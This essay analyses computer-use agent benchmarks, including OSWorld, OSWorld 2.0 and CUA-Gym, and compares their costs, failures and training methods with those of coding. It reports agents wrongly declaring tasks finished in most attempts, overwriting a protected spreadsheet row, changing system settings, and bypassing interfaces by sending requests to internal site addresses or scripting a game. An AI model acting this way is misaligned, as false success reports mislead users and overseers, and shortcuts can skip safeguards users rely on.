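OpenClaw beats AgentS3 by 5 points on tasks with a recipe and trails it by 3 on tasks without one, so the recipes probably explain its lead over AgentS3. But they don't explain most of the 34.5-point gap between Opus's overall scores with the screen alone and with OpenClaw, because AgentS3 has no recipes and still raised Opus's score by 27.7 points. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw also solved nearly three times as many as the screen alone.

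The screen-only column shows that tasks with recipes were easier even for agents that couldn't use the recipes, so the drop from 89.4% to 45.6% overstates how much a recipe helps. People tend to write command-line programs for jobs that are common and simple to specify, and these jobs may be easier through any interface.

Without recipes, five of the eight models did worse in OpenClaw than with the screen alone. Two of the five scored zero because they couldn't write commands in OpenClaw's format, and two lost less than three points. The fifth, GPT-5.4, fell from 45.6% to 33.8%. It might have searched for a text solution when a few clicks would have worked, but the scores alone can't show this.

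A recipe includes a program and instructions for using it, both written by people. The screen-only agents received no similar guide to the menus in Notes or Pages. One sentence about the rename feature helped Claude a lot in the code editor, so part of OpenClaw's lead over screen-only agents may come from better instructions. A fairer test would give both agents equally good instructions.

### Solved once and solved every time

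Opus in OpenClaw solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts but only 58.6% all four times. It solved 26.6% of tasks on some attempts but not others, and on these it succeeded a little over half the time.

Each of the four attempts was probably at a different version of the task, not an exact repeat. The benchmark has 169 basic tasks, each in four versions with different names, dates and wording, and every published four-attempt score matches a whole number of tasks out of 169. If the attempts did differ in this way, an agent might have failed one because it was unlucky or because it could not handle a new phrasing or file name.

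If Opus had an independent 73.7% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve nearly all of them at least once in four attempts, but only 30% all four times. The real figures are closer together because Opus solved some tasks every time and never solved others. For a user who wants the same report every Monday, the 58.6% of tasks it solved all four times is probably more informative than its 73.7% average success rate.

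Giving GPT-5.4 a command line made it slightly more successful but no more consistent. Its success rate fell from 79.9% to 36.7% on the screen alone and from 82.8% to 38.5% in OpenClaw, so the inconsistency doesn't come from using a screen.

### Where "45 times" comes from

In a company blog post, *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, Reflex claims that computer use costs 45 times as much as a structured interface. An API lets one program send commands to another and receive the results as data. Reflex gave Claude Sonnet one task in a small web application for managing customers and orders. The agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the latest pending order as delivered.

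One agent clicked through the application using browser-use, a tool for controlling web browsers, and the other called the functions behind the buttons through an API. On average, the screen agent took 53 steps and 17 minutes and used 550,976 input tokens. The API agent took 8 calls and 20 seconds and used 12,151 input tokens. The screen agent used about 45 times as many input tokens as the API agent.

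The screen agent took 6.6 times as many steps and read 6.8 times as many tokens per step, so the two factors contribute about equally to the ratio. The ratio is based on only three screen runs, which used between 407,000 and 751,000 tokens, so the individual ratios range from about 33 to 62.

These runs all used a 14-step walkthrough, and the 45x figure doesn't include the cost of writing it. Reflex wrote it after the screen agent, given the original instructions, accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on without scrolling down to the others. Reflex says this failure "is not a model problem", because the agent had no sign that the page continued, whereas the API's reply included the number of pages. A reader objected in a Hacker News discussion of the post, *Computer Use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs*, that failing to scroll is a model problem. The reader has the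 better argument, since a person looking for all the pending reviews would normally check further down the page, although the API did make the mistake easier to avoid.

Reflex has a commercial interest in the result because its software includes a plugin that creates such APIs automatically. In what appears to be another version of the post, Reflex calls screen agents obsolete for applications whose design a company controls. But Reflex published its code and data, and it concedes that screen agents remain the right choice for software that a customer can't modify.

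The Mac results show how much the ratio depends on the text tools. The table compares average input tokens and steps per task. For the Mac tasks, the text version used OpenClaw.

| Task and model | Screen only | With text tools |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews, Claude Sonnet | 551,000 tokens, 53 steps | 12,000 tokens, 8 steps |
| Mac tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 177,000 tokens, 27 steps | 263,000 tokens, 9 steps |
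| Mac tasks, GPT-5.4 | 127,000 tokens, 13 steps | 153,000 tokens, 7 steps |
| Mac tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127,000 tokens, 27 steps | 122,000 tokens, 7 steps |

For Opus, a Mac task cost $0.98 through the screen and $1.35 in OpenClaw. OpenClaw took a third as many steps but used nearly five times as many tokens per step, probably because it sends a long list of tools and recipes with every request. Reflex's agent, by contrast, had only a few commands, all made for a single application. Opus succeeded more often in OpenClaw, though, so dividing cost by success rate gives $1.83 per solved task there, compared with $2.50 through the screen.

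Reflex also argues that better models can't reduce the number of steps because the interface sets it. But the interface only sets a minimum, and the agents tested may have been far above it. In Reflex's own runs, the same model with the same walkthrough took between 43 and 68 steps. On the Mac tasks, GPT-5.4 needed half as many steps as Opus with the same screens.

### Choosing between clicks and code

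Since text works better for some steps and the screen for others, a natural solution is an agent that can use both. With both available in the code editor, Sonnet 4 scored 50.7%, slightly above mini-swe-agent's 48.8%. This looks promising, but a two-point difference on 300 problems could be chance.

Aggarwal and Welleck also counted how often their agents used text commands and how often they used the screen. On HumanEval, all the actions were text commands. When the agents copied the design of a web page, 87.5% were screen actions, mostly to compare the result with the original. These choices were sensible in most cases, but the agents also changed editor settings entirely through the screen, although mini-swe-agent did just as well without it.

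Giving a model more options can also lower its success rate. On Mac tasks that involve several programs, GPT-5.4 solved 48.6% with the screen alone, 41.4% in AgentS3 and 45.0% in OpenClaw. When Fu and colleagues scored parts of these tasks separately, GPT-5.4's success at changing system settings fell from 90% on the screen to 30% in OpenClaw. Opus solved 20.7% of the same multi-program tasks on the screen and 63.6% in OpenClaw, so the best setup depends on the model as well as the task.

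Weaker models have trouble with text tools too. When asked to find a passcode in an email, the small Qwen3VL-8B twice called a tool that didn't exist, then reported that there was no passcode without having opened the mailbox. An agent using the screen can also give up before checking everything, as Reflex's agent did when it stopped after the first review.

In the earlier spreadsheet example, a good hybrid agent would change "Amt" to "Amount" with a short script, then take a screenshot to check whether the longer heading still fits its column. The script avoids the risk of typing into the wrong cell, and the screenshot shows a problem that the file's contents might not reveal. If the spreadsheet were inside a company's old accounting program with no command line or API, the agent would have to do both steps through the screen.

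## From two-minute tasks to ninety-minute workflows

Most of the tasks described so far take a person a few minutes, but office work also includes jobs that take hours. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, has built benchmarks for both: OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, and OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take about an hour and a half. Agents now do well on OSWorld but much less well on OSWorld 2.0, and how they fail helps show whether the difficulty comes from using screens or from long tasks in general.

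### OSWorld

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, first released in April 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. In one of them, the user wants copies of the last two slides in a presentation. A set-up script puts a virtual machine into a fixed starting state, and the agent works with the mouse and keyboard. When the agent stops, a second script checks only the resulting file or setting, so the agent can complete the task in any way.

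In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. The models had trouble finding controls and often didn't know how the programs worked.

The laboratory released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results, shows how quickly scores then rose. The table includes only models that were allowed up to 100 steps and had no separate tool for running code.

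| Model | Tested | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | July 2025 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0 |

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that could run code as well as click reached 90.2% in July 2026. Most of these figures come from a single run over about 360 tasks, so a difference of two or three points between models could be chance. The step limit matters more, as Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% when limited to 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

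### What an OSWorld score measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the OSWorld benchmark and found that about 15% of its tasks need only a terminal and that an agent can rely heavily on Python scripts for a further 30%. Some models downloaded software packages to edit spreadsheets. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model is good at using graphical interfaces.

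But scripts can't explain all of the progress. Suppose Fable 5 solved every task in both of those groups without really using the screen. To reach 86%, it would still have needed another 41 percentage points from the remaining 55% of tasks, which do depend on the interface. That means solving about three-quarters of them, whereas the best model in 2024 solved only 12% of the whole benchmark.

Faulty tasks and checks also affect the scores. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of work on some 300 reported problems. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the checker rejected one of two reasonable ways to treat the empty line between them. Another was to paste a picture at the cursor, which the set-up script positioned by pressing the Down key eight times. This went wrong if LibreOffice hadn't finished loading. Epoch AI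 still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks after the July revision. It also found that 10% rely on live web data, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often benchmarks wrongly mark attempts as failures. Two AI models from different companies each reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, along with the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of those attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed. The benchmarks were wrong on 15.3% of the 150 attempts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

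The reviewers found that 10 of 57 OSWorld verdicts were wrong. In eight, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. The other two came from broken tasks, such as one that required the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery.

If the same share of Fable 5's failures were wrong, its true score would be about 88%. The share is probably higher for a strong model, because ordinary failures disappear as models improve while impossible tasks remain. However, Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they can't say how many passes were wrong. The human score also comes from the original tasks and checkers. Models have probably caught up with the people in that study on short tasks, but the benchmark is too noisy to show whether the models have surpassed them, or by how much.

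### Longer work

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The times are rough because two annotators each chose a range such as "2–5 hours" and the researchers combined the midpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when limited to one action per step, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

The tasks use desktop programs and 31 websites that the team built and hosts, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank. This keeps the pages from changing between tests. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, a language model simulates a user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

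Yuan and colleagues describe the workflows as authentic, and many of the receipts and documents are real or adapted from real ones. But about 90% of the tasks came from a small team of annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and drew on online discussions and their own experience. Only a small fraction came from interviews with professionals. Two people completed each task during quality checks, which shows that the tasks are possible but doesn't give a human success rate to compare with the 72% on OSWorld.

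Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which test the final state. Programs do most of the checking, while a model's judgement accounts for 11.5% of the total score. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which an agent meets every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it meets, with some counting more than others.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a user who attended NeurIPS, an AI conference, and gave a talk at Stanford wants to be reimbursed for the registration, flights and hotels. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the university's rules are open in a word processor. According to the instruction, an earlier claim contains the user's personal details. An agent has to find the relevant facts, enter them in the expense system and attach the evidence.

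The attempt Yuan and colleagues describe used 493 of its 500 steps. By step 9 the agent had read that each type of expense needs an account code, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then opened the inbox and worked through the receipts. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in fees and $247.38 in taxes, so the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99.

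At step 139 it opened the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions by "Travel" and found two charges for flights and two for accommodation, which it checked against the receipts. It later wrote a Python script that put screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. It began the form at step 290, entered five expenses, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

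The agent earned a partial score of 0.76. It made mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Binary completion scoring would count this as a failure, and an accounts department might well return the claim. The task can also include a new email that changes what the user should claim, and inconsistent evidence that the agent should ask about before submitting.

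An agent with text access to the email, bank and expense systems would face the same rules and receipts, but it would probably have less to remember between reading a fact and using it. The screen agent read the account codes at step 9 and started the form 281 steps later. An agent that drops old screenshots would have lost the codes by then. Working through screens can therefore make long tasks harder even when the agent clicks correctly every time.

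### The scores from June to November

The launch results depend on whether an agent can batch its actions, or send several in one step. With one action per step, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks and had a partial score of 49.3%. With batching, it reached 20.6% and 54.8%, the best results at launch. The table below includes only results with batched actions, a 500-step limit and each model's highest listed effort setting. The later scores come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. Snorkel AI helped fund and develop the benchmark.

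| Model | Listed | Binary completion (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | At launch | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | At launch | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | At launch | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By November | 27.3 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | By November | 31.4 | 68.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By November | 39.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | By November | 44.3 | 77.7 |

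The best completion rate more than doubled in about five months. The exact gain is uncertain because the leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at every effort setting, with no explanation of how they differ. Some entries also seem to leave out tasks. A score of 44.33% matches 43 out of 97 tasks, but no whole number out of 108. If the other 11 tasks counted as failures, the rate would be 39.8%. The 20.6% for Opus 4.8 also fits 22 out of 107 better than any whole number out of 108.

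Headlines usually report binary completion, as does Epoch AI's OSWorld 2.0 chart. This measure ignores partial progress, so it can make an agent look less capable than it is. The partial score counts that progress but can make an agent look more useful than it is. On the tasks they didn't complete, Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the credit and the higher Opus 5 entry earned about 60%.

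Completing a task requires meeting every checkpoint. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 94%, it would complete only about 19% of tasks. To complete half, it would need about 97.5% per checkpoint. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task will miss many together, but small gains in per-checkpoint accuracy can still produce large gains in task completion.

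The launch models were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task with batching, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task, or nearly $200 per completed task. In 1.6 hours, most office workers earn less than either model cost per completed task.

Raising the step limit helped some models but not others. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, performing one action per step, completed 4.6%, 13% and 13.9% at those same limits. A higher limit helps an agent that is still working when it reaches the limit, but not one that has already declared the job finished.

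Longer tasks had lower completion rates. The table shows results for two launch models. Scores are best compared within each column, because GPT-5.5 batched its actions and Opus 4.7 apparently didn't.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Opus 4.7 completed (%) | GPT-5.5 completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
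| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| More than 163 minutes | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 shorter tasks and only one of the 38 that take at least 137 minutes. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the leading agents score about 80% on the original OSWorld, while these two agents completed less than a quarter of even the shortest group of new tasks. The new tasks also require more facts and more applications, and their results must pass many more checks.

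### How the attempts fail

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agents can generally click and write code but lose track of the task. Some forget a required file format or naming rule, and others miss information that arrives late. In a purchasing task, a manager posts rules in a team chat, then makes an exception for one item and later changes both the hardware budget and the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept that row intact but missed a late approval.

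Agents also guess when they should ask. In an application for a visa document, the financial certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user for a corrected certificate and checked it before submitting. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications.

Most attempts also ended too soon. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour of four models, including itself, from written reports on each attempt, and people verified the labels. By these labels, GPT-5.5 stopped early or wrongly declared success in 90 of 108 attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so in 86. Running out of steps or time substantially limited GPT-5.5 in only one attempt and Opus 4.7 in 26. In most cases, the agents had time to check their work but didn't use it well.

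They also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them, although they made many. At least 84% of each model's attempts ended with something in the final state that didn't meet the requirements, such as a wrong value or a missing file. Similarly, the audit by Dong and colleagues found that among 122 genuine failures on five older benchmarks, problems with planning and checking outnumbered problems with locating and operating controls.

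The models still have some trouble with the screen. By the same labels, GPT-5.5 misread or mislocated something on the screen in 22 attempts, Opus 4.7 in 50 and MiniMax M3 in 66. GPT-5.5's count may be lower partly because it used the screen less, working through the visible interface to any significant extent in only 29 attempts. Nearly half of Opus's attempts included such an error, although the error may not have caused the failure.

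Some failures may be scoring mistakes. Opus 4.7 handled the visa application correctly but lost marks because the checker didn't recognise an equivalent form of an answer. About 40% of attempts by both leading models were labelled as having a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or checker recorded. The definition is broad and includes expired sessions and unexpected resets, so this is not an error rate. But binary completion is very sensitive to scoring mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejected just 1% of correct checkpoints, independently, a perfect agent would fail about 24% of tasks with 27 checkpoints.

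### Screen problems and problems of long work

The researchers tagged each task with one or more of ten types of difficulty. Three depend directly on images or on the timing of the display. The other seven also occur in long programming jobs, where an agent may have to reconcile several documents, follow a guide or cope with a change in requirements. This two-way split is approximate and isn't part of the benchmark. The table shows partial scores at launch, which again are best compared within each column.

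| Type of difficulty | Tasks | Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mainly visual or tied to the display* | | | |
| Precise positions, shapes or timing | 45 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Editing images, sound, video or 3D models | 30 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Display changes before the agent acts | 6 | 36.1 | 57.8 |
| *Shared with long coding jobs* | | | |
| Combining several sources | 46 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
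| Inferring facts that nobody has stated | 43 | 50.4 | 47.3 |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 48.0 | 51.4 |
| Following a tutorial or example | 22 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| Reacting to new messages | 10 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Asking the user for help | 6 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| *All tasks* | 108 | 49.1 | 49.5 |

Yuan and colleagues say that agents score lowest where they must recover and maintain hidden state, meaning facts that matter but aren't visible on the current screen. The raw scores don't support this very well. Opus 4.7 did slightly better than its average when it had to infer unstated facts or track many items, and it scored lowest on changing displays and tutorials. The researchers rely mainly on a separate analysis in which they judged whether each difficulty had actually blocked an agent, which is reasonable because a task is often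 tagged with several difficulties.

The two models differ more clearly on tasks that need visual precision. Opus scored 43.9% on these tasks and about 53% on the others. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% and about 48%, so it did no worse when precision was needed. If precise visual work were beyond language models in general, GPT-5.5 should have done worse on it too. It may have used code to avoid some of the difficulty, but that would still show it could get the visual information it needed.

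Part of the visual difficulty would also remain without a graphical interface. In one task, an agent has to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a design program, from an engineering drawing. The agent worked largely through Python, but it misunderstood the drawing, got the dimensions and holes wrong, and scored only 0.35. A coding agent working without FreeCAD's menus would need to understand the same drawing.

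Moving displays are stronger evidence of a problem specific to screens. On a travel site, an advertisement keeps drifting while the model decides where to click, so the close button has moved by the time it clicks. The researchers call some tasks of this kind structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots, which fits the first meaning of "fundamentally harder". But Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement in one attempt. Only six of the 108 tasks have this difficulty, and the team included them deliberately, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is in ordinary work.

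The scores for those six tasks also don't reliably measure reaction time. One task is a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. GPT-5.5 passed it by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so the researchers counted the difficulty as untested.

Tasks that people finish quickly can still be hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the five models, while 44% were hard. Yuan and colleagues define easy as an average partial score above 0.7 and hard as one below 0.3. They attribute this difficulty to moving pop-ups and the need to check images or video by eye. The group has at most 25 tasks, so the percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that vision and timing cause some difficulty that task length doesn't explain.

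### A small world in every application

Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, gives the most developed argument that computer use differs fundamentally from coding. In his view, the buttons and fields show the agent only part of how a program works. To predict what an action will do, the agent must work out the program's own categories, rules and conditions. If a Submit button is greyed out, for example, the agent can't tell from the button which condition the user has failed to meet.

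Su adds that every application has its own conventions, and that these keep changing. GitHub calls a piece of work an issue, Jira a ticket and Trello a card. One shop asks for a login before payment, while another takes the payment first. He argues that mathematics and code belong to formal systems with more regular rules. He considers it implausible that a single model could store all the peculiarities of the digital world.

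Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Employees know from experience which purchases need approval and how their company handles expenses. Su's extreme example is the control panel for Amazon's cloud services. Professionals may train for months to learn how hundreds of services fit together. He therefore expects that agents will need a way to keep learning on the job.

OSWorld 2.0 gives some evidence relevant to this argument, though it was not designed as an independent test of it and Su was one of its advisers. The expense claim partly fits his description, because its requirements come from a policy document and an old report as well as the form itself. But the agent found both documents. Its mistakes came from failing to carry details through to the finished claim rather than from failing to infer a hidden rule.

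The self-hosted websites are a better test of whether models have to learn each application from scratch. The sites were new when the benchmark appeared, yet the models tested at launch met about half of the checkpoints, and Opus 5 later met more than two-thirds. Models must therefore apply a good deal of what they learned from other software. However, the sites imitate well-known services and share a technical framework, so they may be easier to learn than a company's own accounting system. Later models may also have trained on similar tasks.

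Results on tutorial tasks give Su's argument some support. GPT-5.5 scored lowest on tasks that require it to follow a guide, a video or a previous example, and Opus 4.7 also scored well below its average on them. An agent that can't reliably learn a procedure from instructions will have even more trouble when nobody has written the procedure down. Some of the low scores are due to video, though, because agents look at separate frames and can miss how long a transition lasts.

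One reply to Su is that large codebases also hide a great deal. A function may depend on a setting in another file, an old database or a convention that only one programmer remembers. A coding agent that changes the function can break something elsewhere without seeing any error. Long programming jobs therefore require the same kind of inference, so success at them is some reason to expect progress in using applications.

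But a coding agent can usually search the files. To learn when an expense system rejects a claim, it can read the function that checks claims, whereas a screen agent may have to submit one and see what happens. Submitting a claim takes longer and may be impossible to undo. The difference narrows when the code calls an outside service that the agent can't inspect, or when an application has good documentation. The disadvantage Su identifies is real, but it varies with what an agent can access, and some coding tasks share it.

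### Do agents avoid the interface?

Agents sometimes get around this disadvantage by bypassing the graphical interface. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that they "mostly avoid the interface" because they are bad at using it. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It inspected the website's code, found the internal address that handles reservations and sent the booking there directly. In another task, GPT-5.5 and an Opus model bought a train ticket the same way.

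Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it is developing a system in which a separate, faster component controls the mouse and keyboard. It calls larger models and more tokens a dead end. Its examples are real, but the behaviour labels show that the claim is too general.

| Main way of working | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, files or internal interfaces | 77 attempts | 15 attempts | 18 attempts |
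| Visible interface | 5 attempts | 29 attempts | 15 attempts |
| Deliberate mixture of both | 22 attempts | 51 attempts | 67 attempts |
| Repeated searching, or other | 4 attempts | 13 attempts | 8 attempts |

GPT-5.5 mostly avoided the interface, but Opus 4.7 used it significantly in 87 of 108 attempts, often together with code. Yuan and colleagues found that agents bypassed the visible interface in fewer than half of each model's attempts (27 for GPT-5.5 and 45 for Opus 4.7), although Steelman Labs also says that agents bypassed most tasks instead of solving them as intended. Most of Opus's bypasses involved changing the system's settings or software. The analysis doesn't count ordinary use of a script to edit a file as a bypass.

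A model that avoids the screen isn't necessarily bad at using it, either. GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 output tokens per task, compared with 150,000 for Opus 4.7 with batched actions, and their partial scores were almost equal. Steelman Labs' argument that taking a website's code apart is harder than the click it replaces may therefore hold for people but not for models. Su's argument suggests that models may also use code because it can contain information the screen leaves out.

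The shortcuts have drawbacks. GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row in the purchasing task because it edited the file directly, and an agent that sends commands to an internal address may skip a warning the user would have wanted to see. Some tasks can only be done through the screen. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need ordinary reactions and mouse control. People complete more than 95% of them, and models do far worse. A faster controller could help with these tasks and with drifting pop-ups, but it wouldn't make an agent notice a changed budget or check its claim before submitting it.

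Results so far count against Steelman Labs' July 2026 prediction that larger models and more tokens lead to a dead end. The best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6% at the time, and by November Opus 5 had reached either 31.4% or 44.3% with the same kind of batched actions. The leaderboard doesn't show how often Opus 5 clicked and how often it wrote scripts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better use of the screen.

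## Training on a desktop by trial and reward

The one difference Douglas grants between computer use and coding is that computer use is slightly harder to put into feedback loops. Whether "slightly" is right depends on what a lab must build before a model can practise on a desktop, and on how much the model learns from each attempt.

### The same job as code and on a desktop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works for whole tasks much as it does for single clicks. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The model therefore learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward.

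Suppose an agent must pad employee numbers to five digits, so that 42 becomes 00042. A coding agent can practise this by writing a function, and a computer-use agent by working in a spreadsheet. The desktop column below follows a training task from *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Copy the project into a fresh, isolated folder | Restore a virtual machine from a saved state, create the workbook and open it in LibreOffice |
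| Attempt | The model edits the function through text commands | The model looks at screenshots, clicks and types until it stops or runs out of steps |
| Check | A unit test calls the function with 42 and compares the answer with "00042" | A script saves the workbook, opens the file and inspects cells B2 to B6 |
| Clean up | Delete the folder | Reset the virtual machine |

The two rounds have the same structure, though the desktop round needs more waiting and machinery. A bigger difference is that many software projects already have unit tests to check the result, and researchers can turn programmers' past changes into practice tasks. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCALECUA* that a desktop task begins as only a running program and an instruction, with nothing to score the result. Somebody has to write the instruction, the starting state and the scoring script and make sure they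 match, which Wang and colleagues say takes an expert hours per task.

### What one success costs

On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task. At 5 seconds per step, one rollout would take 26.5 minutes. Five seconds is reasonable for a model that doesn't reason much between clicks, since *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) reports 4.0 seconds per step for ByteDance's own model. Opus would probably be slower. It wrote about 150,000 tokens per task even when it batched its actions, and generating them at 50 tokens per second would take 50 minutes.

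If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, it needs 100 rollouts on average for one success, or about 44 hours of machine time. With sixteen rollouts per round, about 85% of rounds would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them if it were rewarded only for finishing tasks.

A hundred machines can run the hundred rollouts at once and finish in 26.5 minutes, but they still use 44 machine-hours in total. Adding machines doesn't shorten a single rollout, and the model needs new rollouts after each update, so a thousand updates in a row, each waiting for a full rollout, would take 18 days. ByteDance reduced the waiting by updating its model as soon as enough rollouts had finished and keeping the slower ones for a later update.

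Partial rewards let the model learn more from the same rollouts. Suppose the task has ten equal stages and the agent has a 63% chance of getting through each, and so a 1% chance of completing all ten. If the script awards a tenth of the reward per stage, an attempt that completes six stages scores higher than one that stops after two. The model can then learn from nearly every round, even if no attempt finishes the task.

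Starting the agent partway through the task saves even more. The table uses the same ten stages, on the assumption that failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

| Starting point | Chance of finishing | Length of one rollout | Machine time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 1% | 26.5 minutes | 44 hours |
| Halfway | 10% | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Last stage | 63% | 2.7 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

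Lv and colleagues automated a version of this. Their system looks through a failed attempt for the first step that went off course. It then splits the task at its intermediate goals and gives each piece its own starting state and check. Before training, the system measures how often the model solves each task and drops those with success rates outside a range such as 10% to 90%. It draws most of its practice from the remaining tasks with weights of

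w = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

where p is a running estimate of the model's success rate on the task. A task that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it solves 10% of the time has a weight of 0.28. The 1% task wouldn't enter training at all until the system had split it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 68.7% on OSWorld, compared with 56.7% for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, EvoCUA-32B.

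### Patel's objections of June 2025

In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave three reasons to bet against reliable computer use by the end of 2026:

1. Longer tasks need longer rollouts. An agent may have to do two hours' worth of work before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, and processing images makes this more expensive.
2. There is no large body of recorded computer use for pretraining. He quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text data available in 1980.
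3. Methods that look simple in hindsight take a long time to perfect. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward.

The objection about rollouts is right that long tasks make them slow, but it probably overstates how slow. The OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours, while the rollout in the example takes less than half an hour. An agent doesn't read or type at human speed, so a task that takes a person two hours needn't take an agent as long.

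Images can make an attempt too long to train on in one piece. Wang and colleagues estimate that an attempt of 100 turns can reach about 200,000 tokens, but their training set-up allows only 144,000. They therefore split each attempt into overlapping samples, replace the older screenshots with a short placeholder, and give every sample the reward of the whole attempt. Lv and colleagues instead keep a moving window of five to eight recent screenshots. An attempt of 50 steps then becomes roughly ten training samples rather than 50, and training runs 2.83 times as fast.

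Training can also make attempts shorter. Wang and colleagues' model began to send several actions in one turn, although it was not directly rewarded for this. This shortened attempts by 33% to 45% with no loss of performance. The model mostly combined predictable actions, such as typing text and then pressing a key, and still sent about nine in ten left clicks alone. The researchers think the limit on turns led the model to group actions, because attempts that ran out of turns earned less reward.

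But that limit was 100 turns, less than a third of the 318 steps in the example. *Qwen-CUA* describes training on longer workflows, with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors and tens of thousands of environments running at once. Developers can evidently train at that scale, but it is less clear how much a model learns from a very long attempt when the only feedback comes at the end.

### Building 110 places to practise

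Wang and colleagues, from the University of Hong Kong, Alibaba's Qwen team and two other universities, published most of CUA-Gym's design and costs, which answers several of these questions. Its 110 environments consist of 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications. Real websites are poorly suited to training because they require logins, limit requests and can't be reset.

AI agents built the imitations. One studied the real product and wrote a specification, another wrote the code, and a third clicked every button and reported anything that didn't match. A program can load any starting state into the finished application, so the same imitation mail service can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for the next. Many agents can use the same application at once without seeing one another's changes.

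In his essay, Patel had wondered whether models could write interfaces well enough to generate "millions of toy UIs" to practise on. Even if they could, he thought, the method would take a long time to work out. CUA-Gym appeared eleven months later. Progress in coding had directly helped computer use by making practice environments cheaper to build.

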